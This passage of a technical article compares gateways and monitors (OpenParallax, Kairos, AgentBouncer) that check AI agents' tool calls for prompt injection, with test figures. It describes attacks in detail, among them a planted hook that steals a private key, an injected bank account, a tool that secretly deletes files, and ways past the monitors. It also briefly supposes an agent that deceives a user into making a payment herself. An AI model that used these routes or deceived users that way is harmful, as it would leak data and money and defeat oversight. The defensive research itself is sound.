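| 3 | A person | 1 | Not reported | Not reported |

Fokou tested the validator with 280 harmful calls and 50 legitimate ones. With its default settings, it blocked 277 of the harmful calls and none of the legitimate ones. With its strictest settings, it blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 legitimate ones. The strictest settings run the classifier on everything, while the default settings send seven types of action, including writing files and sending email, straight to the language model.

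The classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrong refusals. Fokou had trained it to recognise prompt injections in text, and it classified ordinary emails and file contents as attacks with complete confidence. Fokou proposes the obvious remedy of retraining it on labelled actions. The language model caused the other four wrong refusals, on commands that follow the same path under both settings. Fokou attributes these to variation between runs, so another run with the default settings might also refuse some legitimate calls. Even without that variation, zero refusals in 50 calls is compatible with a true refusal rate of almost 6 percent.

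The language model also made the decisions to allow the three attacks that the default settings missed. It classified deleting a temporary file as low-risk, the address of a web request as plausible, and a command that prints settings as harmless. Because the model receives so little information about the task, it couldn't determine whether these actions matched what the user wanted.

These figures measure only how well the validator judges calls. Fokou's test program sent each call directly to the validator, as though an attacker already controlled the agent completely. It therefore didn't test whether the split between agent and engine would stop that attacker from bypassing the validator.

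Fokou chose this method because the ordinary one showed no difference. In preliminary runs with the validator switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request, so a gateway would have had nothing to block. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did comply in a brief manual test. The case for the validator depends on models like this one and on attacks that the stronger models would not recognise.

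The test set also helped shape the rules. Early tests revealed gaps, such as missing rules for files that hold credentials. Fokou closed them, added 17 text patterns, and then reported the results above. Improving a policy this way is normal, but the final score measures how well the rules handle attacks Fokou had already seen. Testing the rules on a fresh set of attacks, which the paper doesn't do, would give a better estimate of how well they handle new ones.

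The counts in the table add up to 280, but the default settings blocked only 277 attacks. The counts may come from the strictest settings, or they may show which tier decided each call, including calls it allowed. This matters because Fokou uses the table to argue that the system stays safe on its first two tiers alone. If the counts come from the strictest settings, the default settings probably rely more on the language model, since they skip the classifier for seven types of action. By the table's figures, the language model blocked 73 attacks, about a quarter of the total. An operator who limits daily model evaluations should therefore make the gateway refuse uncertain calls once the limit is reached, rather than decide them without the model.

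This implementation causes part of the delay. Fokou expects a classifier of this kind to take 10 to 50 milliseconds and blames the extra time on how the program loads it. Without a fix, 50 calls that each reach the classifier would add about 97 seconds to a task, roughly as long as the model takes in the earlier example. Fokou says fixed rules settle most legitimate actions in under a millisecond, but gives no count.

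### What a call leaves out

Even a perfect judge would have to rely on what the call declares. The command `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does, and a tool's description can be misleading. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that correctly checks whether a set of code changes is well formed, but also deletes a system file. Neither the call nor the tool's reply mentions the deletion.

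Calls that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. The gateway lets the shop's agent read customers' addresses, which it needs to arrange deliveries, and email customers. If the agent reads one customer's address and emails it to another, the gateway allows both calls and the shop leaks personal data. OpenParallax's validator evaluates each action separately, which prevents a long conversation from gradually swaying its decisions but also prevents it from detecting patterns across actions.

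For some combinations, the gateway only has to store a number, such as the total already refunded on an order. For others, it needs information about where the data came from, what a running program is doing, or what happens next.

### Labels that follow the data

The gateway can connect the address to the email by labelling data when the agent reads it. In OpenParallax, the component that reads a file gives its contents one of four labels, from public to restricted, based on the file's location and patterns in the text. If the agent later proposes to send content derived from a restricted file over the network, the validator refuses. The labels were on during Fokou's tests, but the paper doesn't report their effect separately. They also depend on someone having written a rule that recognises the sensitive data.

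The difficulty is to know that content is derived from a file after it has passed through a language model. Kairos, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built, compares values. It keeps a record of everything the agent has read from sources that the operator trusts, and a separate record of everything sensitive. It then decides each effect as follows:

```
refuse   if an explicit rule forbids the effect
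release  if the values that steer it came from a trusted source
         and the destination may receive the data it carries
defer    otherwise
```

The values that steer an effect include its recipient, its destination and the command it runs. An email's recipient may not come from an untrusted source, though its text may, since a summary of a customer's letter has to contain parts of the letter. In the shop, this rule would catch the planted bank account because its number came from delivery notes, which anyone can write. Kairos would defer the refund even if nobody had made a list of approved accounts.

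The comparison ignores capitalization and spaces but otherwise requires an exact match. It fails if the agent rewrites a value, for example by translating it. It also can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical one that the operator trusts. Hempel and colleagues therefore claim protection only when the agent doesn't deliberately disguise data.

A stricter system could give everything the agent produces the labels of everything it has read. That would close the gap, but once the agent had read any untrusted text, almost every effect would need a separate decision. A support agent would reach that point with the customer's first message.

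### Checking what a program does

A monitor can detect what a script does as it runs. A program must send a request, called a system call, to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. AgentBouncer, the system that Joos and Pradel built for coding agents, intercepts these requests before the kernel carries them out. The misleading tool can still check the code changes, but its request to delete the system file fails.

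AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge whether the task needs a request and whether the request is safe. If the need is unclear, the model has to be more certain that the request is safe. Judging every request with the model would take about 25 hours per task, because a typical task makes some 28,000 requests. AgentBouncer therefore starts with 60 fixed permissions for harmless routine requests and reuses the model's earlier decisions during the task. This leaves the model fewer than eight requests to judge per task on average.

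Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them, such as a planted instruction or a poisoned test file, which gave 340 attacks. They also ran 85 ordinary programming tasks without an attack:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Language model that compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| Monitor that stops a program after a harmful event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
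| Fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Classifier that judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer with its fixed permissions only | 0% | 8.2% |

The defences that inspect only the agent's calls did badly for the reason already given. The plan checker missed every attack hidden in a tool or a test file. The classifier stopped most attacks only by blocking so many calls that the agent could hardly work. With AgentBouncer, 0.25 percent of harmless tool calls failed, and each task took 47 seconds longer and cost about a third of a cent more.

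The monitor that reacts to events detected what programs actually did, but too late. In 24 attacks, the harm was complete by the time the monitor stopped the program. Preventing an effect requires a decision before it happens, even if the program has to wait.

Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of steps that are not clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Some wrote harmful code into a file that runs whenever a user opens a terminal. The judging model's input identified the file the program was trying to change but left out the new text, which Joos and Pradel suggest adding. In two cases, AgentBouncer reused an earlier permission that was too broad. An action can also look harmless when its effect comes only after the agent has finished, as when the agent writes code that an automated build runs the next day.

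AgentBouncer would help the shop less than it would help a programmer. A system call for an encrypted connection gives only an address, so AgentBouncer also sends web traffic through a proxy that can read each request. The proxy could read the amount of a $40 refund and the account it names. The shop's gateway already has that information, which doesn't establish whether the refund is right.

### Waiting for more evidence

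Sometimes a judge makes the wrong decision because it can't predict what an action will lead to. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up a software project by following an online guide. One step is to install a hook, a small script that runs automatically each time a programmer saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block normal work. This one tries to send the programmer's private key to an attacker, but nobody can tell until it runs.

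Kairos can postpone the decision. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and writes the hook to a staged copy of the project that only the agent can see. The agent continues and triggers the hook when it saves its work. The policy blocks the hook's attempt to send the key. A second language model then reviews the held effects and what followed, and discards the hook before it reaches the real project.

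How long Kairos can delay a decision depends on the effect. It can stage a change to a file until the task ends. It can hold a web request that changes something elsewhere while the agent works with a stand-in reply. But when the agent needs the real reply to continue, as when it fetches a page, the judging model has to decide before Kairos sends the request.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 attempted prompt injections, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7 percent without it. A strict version that refused every deferred effect was about equally secure but completed only 42.7 percent. On this benchmark, the security therefore came from the policy, and deferral and the judging model let the agent complete many tasks that the strict version could not. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025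 model, so attacks may succeed less often against current models that have no defence.

On a harder benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8 to 1.7 percent, but the agent completed only 37.1 percent of its tasks while under attack, down from 55.5 percent. Later steps often depended on an effect that Kairos was still holding. On another harder benchmark, in which an attacker repeatedly rewrote its injections, 8.8 percent succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent without a defence. Those successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judging model treated the document's instructions as the user's. Dana would create the same problem by telling the agent to follow any instructions in the customer's letter.

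The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues replaced the virtual machine with an adapter that passed each simulated call to Kairos. Their figures, like Fokou's, measure judgement rather than separation. They also note that no existing benchmark builds an attack from steps that are each legitimate on their own. The planted hook is the best argument for waiting, but nobody has yet measured how often waiting catches such an attack.

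### Undoing an action

If a harmful action gets past every check, the gateway may still be able to reverse it. Before OpenParallax overwrites or deletes a file, it saves a copy, which the user can restore with a command. By default it keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days. If an agent changes hundreds of files in an afternoon, the earliest copies could be gone before anyone notices a mistake, so a higher limit is safer for heavy use. Restoring a file doesn't undo what other programs have already done with the bad version. Fokou reports no test of this feature.

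Snapshots work because the computer holds the complete state of the file. The shop doesn't control a customer's inbox or bank account. Once the gateway has sent an apology to the wrong person, restoring the shop's records doesn't undo that. The shop can ask for a mistaken $900 refund back, but this is a new transaction that the recipient may refuse, and a thief will have moved the money.

Staging has the same limit. Kairos can hold an email or a payment request, but it can't run either one in isolation to see its effects. Running the hook produced the evidence that exposed it, but the harm from a payment to the wrong account appears only after the money is sent. Holding an email or payment does little more than give a person or a model time to review it, and a long hold also delays legitimate refunds.

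Both papers therefore put more weight on the decision before the action. Fokou recommends fixed rules that require a person's approval for irreversible actions outside the computer. Having a person approve every $10 refund would cost the shop more than it saved. The shop already holds large refunds, and it could also hold any refund to an account the customer hasn't used before.

### Harm in the agent's own words

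An agent can do damage without calling a tool. The shop's agent might wrongly tell a customer that she has no legal right to a refund for a broken lamp. It might tell Dana that the gateway is down and that she should pay $900 through the provider's website, where she has her own login. The gateway receives no call in either case, and Dana makes the payment herself, which she is authorized to do.

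Both Fokou and Hempel and colleagues exclude this kind of harm from what their systems are meant to prevent. Fokou leaves misleading text to the model's training and to output filters, and notes that nothing can intervene between the agent's words and the user's judgement. For payments, the shop can reduce the problem by applying the gateway's limits to Dana's login too. An attacker who persuades her would then gain no more than one who persuades the agent.

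If the agent can reach customers only through `send_email`, the gateway can also hold a message, check its recipient and compare some of its claims with the records. The shop could allow refund confirmations only through a template that the gateway fills in after the provider accepts the payment. That would stop the agent from announcing a refund that never happened, but the agent could still explain the returns policy badly, because the gateway has no record that defines a helpful explanation in advance.

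### The gateway as a target

A gateway that holds the keys for payments, email and customer records is worth more to an attacker than any agent it controls. Fokou lists this risk among the limits of OpenParallax, whose security fails entirely if an attacker compromises the engine. The attacker then controls the component that applies the checks, and no longer has to get past a judge or stay under a refund limit.

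The usual reply is that one small program is easier to defend than many agents. Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind a gateway because that provides a single place to check identities and permissions, limit traffic and keep logs. Anderson's requirements also favour this arrangement, since engineers can examine one short program much more thoroughly than a hundred agents that read strangers' messages.

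A simple calculation shows what the reply depends on. Suppose an attacker who breaks into one of the shop's 100 agents can steal an amount L with that agent's own key. Let p be the chance that a given agent falls within a year, and q the chance that the gateway does:

```
100 agents, each with its own key:    expected loss = 100 × p × L
one gateway that holds all 100 keys:  expected loss = q × 100 × L
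```

The gateway is the better choice on average whenever its chance of being broken into, q, is smaller than a single agent's, p. If the agents all share one unrestricted key, the comparison favours the gateway even more, because a break-in at any agent exposes the key. With about 100 agents, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being broken into, the chance that the key is exposed is about 63 percent.

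The average doesn't show the size of each loss. Separate agents tend to lose a little at a time, whereas the gateway loses everything at once, and a shop that could survive ten small thefts might not survive one large one. The calculation also omits the harm a hijacked agent can still do through a working gateway, such as issuing bad refunds below the limit.

The reply fails when the gateway is no longer small. OpenParallax's engine contains all the tools, a web server and the software that runs the classifier. A fault in any of these parts could expose the rest, and together they are too much code to verify completely. Hempel and colleagues limit this growth by keeping the judging model out of the part that confinement depends on. If an attacker persuades that model, the model can release an effect that the policy had deferred, but it can't override a refusal or open another route. The trusted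 part consists of the monitor, the virtual machine software and the host computer, which is still a lot of code.

A gateway also fails when an attacker can control it without breaking into it. Someone who steals an administrator's password can raise the refund limit to $5,000, and the gateway will enforce the new limit. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* treats the infrastructure that manages a gateway as a separate layer to protect, and argues that production systems need security controls beyond the gateway. The shop could require two people to approve policy changes and keep the administration page off the agents' network.

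As the comparison of placements showed, a separate credential service and narrower keys limit what an attacker can do after breaking into the gateway. If the payment provider allows it, the shop can also cap total refunds per day, using a login that the gateway doesn't have. An attacker who took over the gateway could then issue refunds up to the cap, but couldn't raise it.
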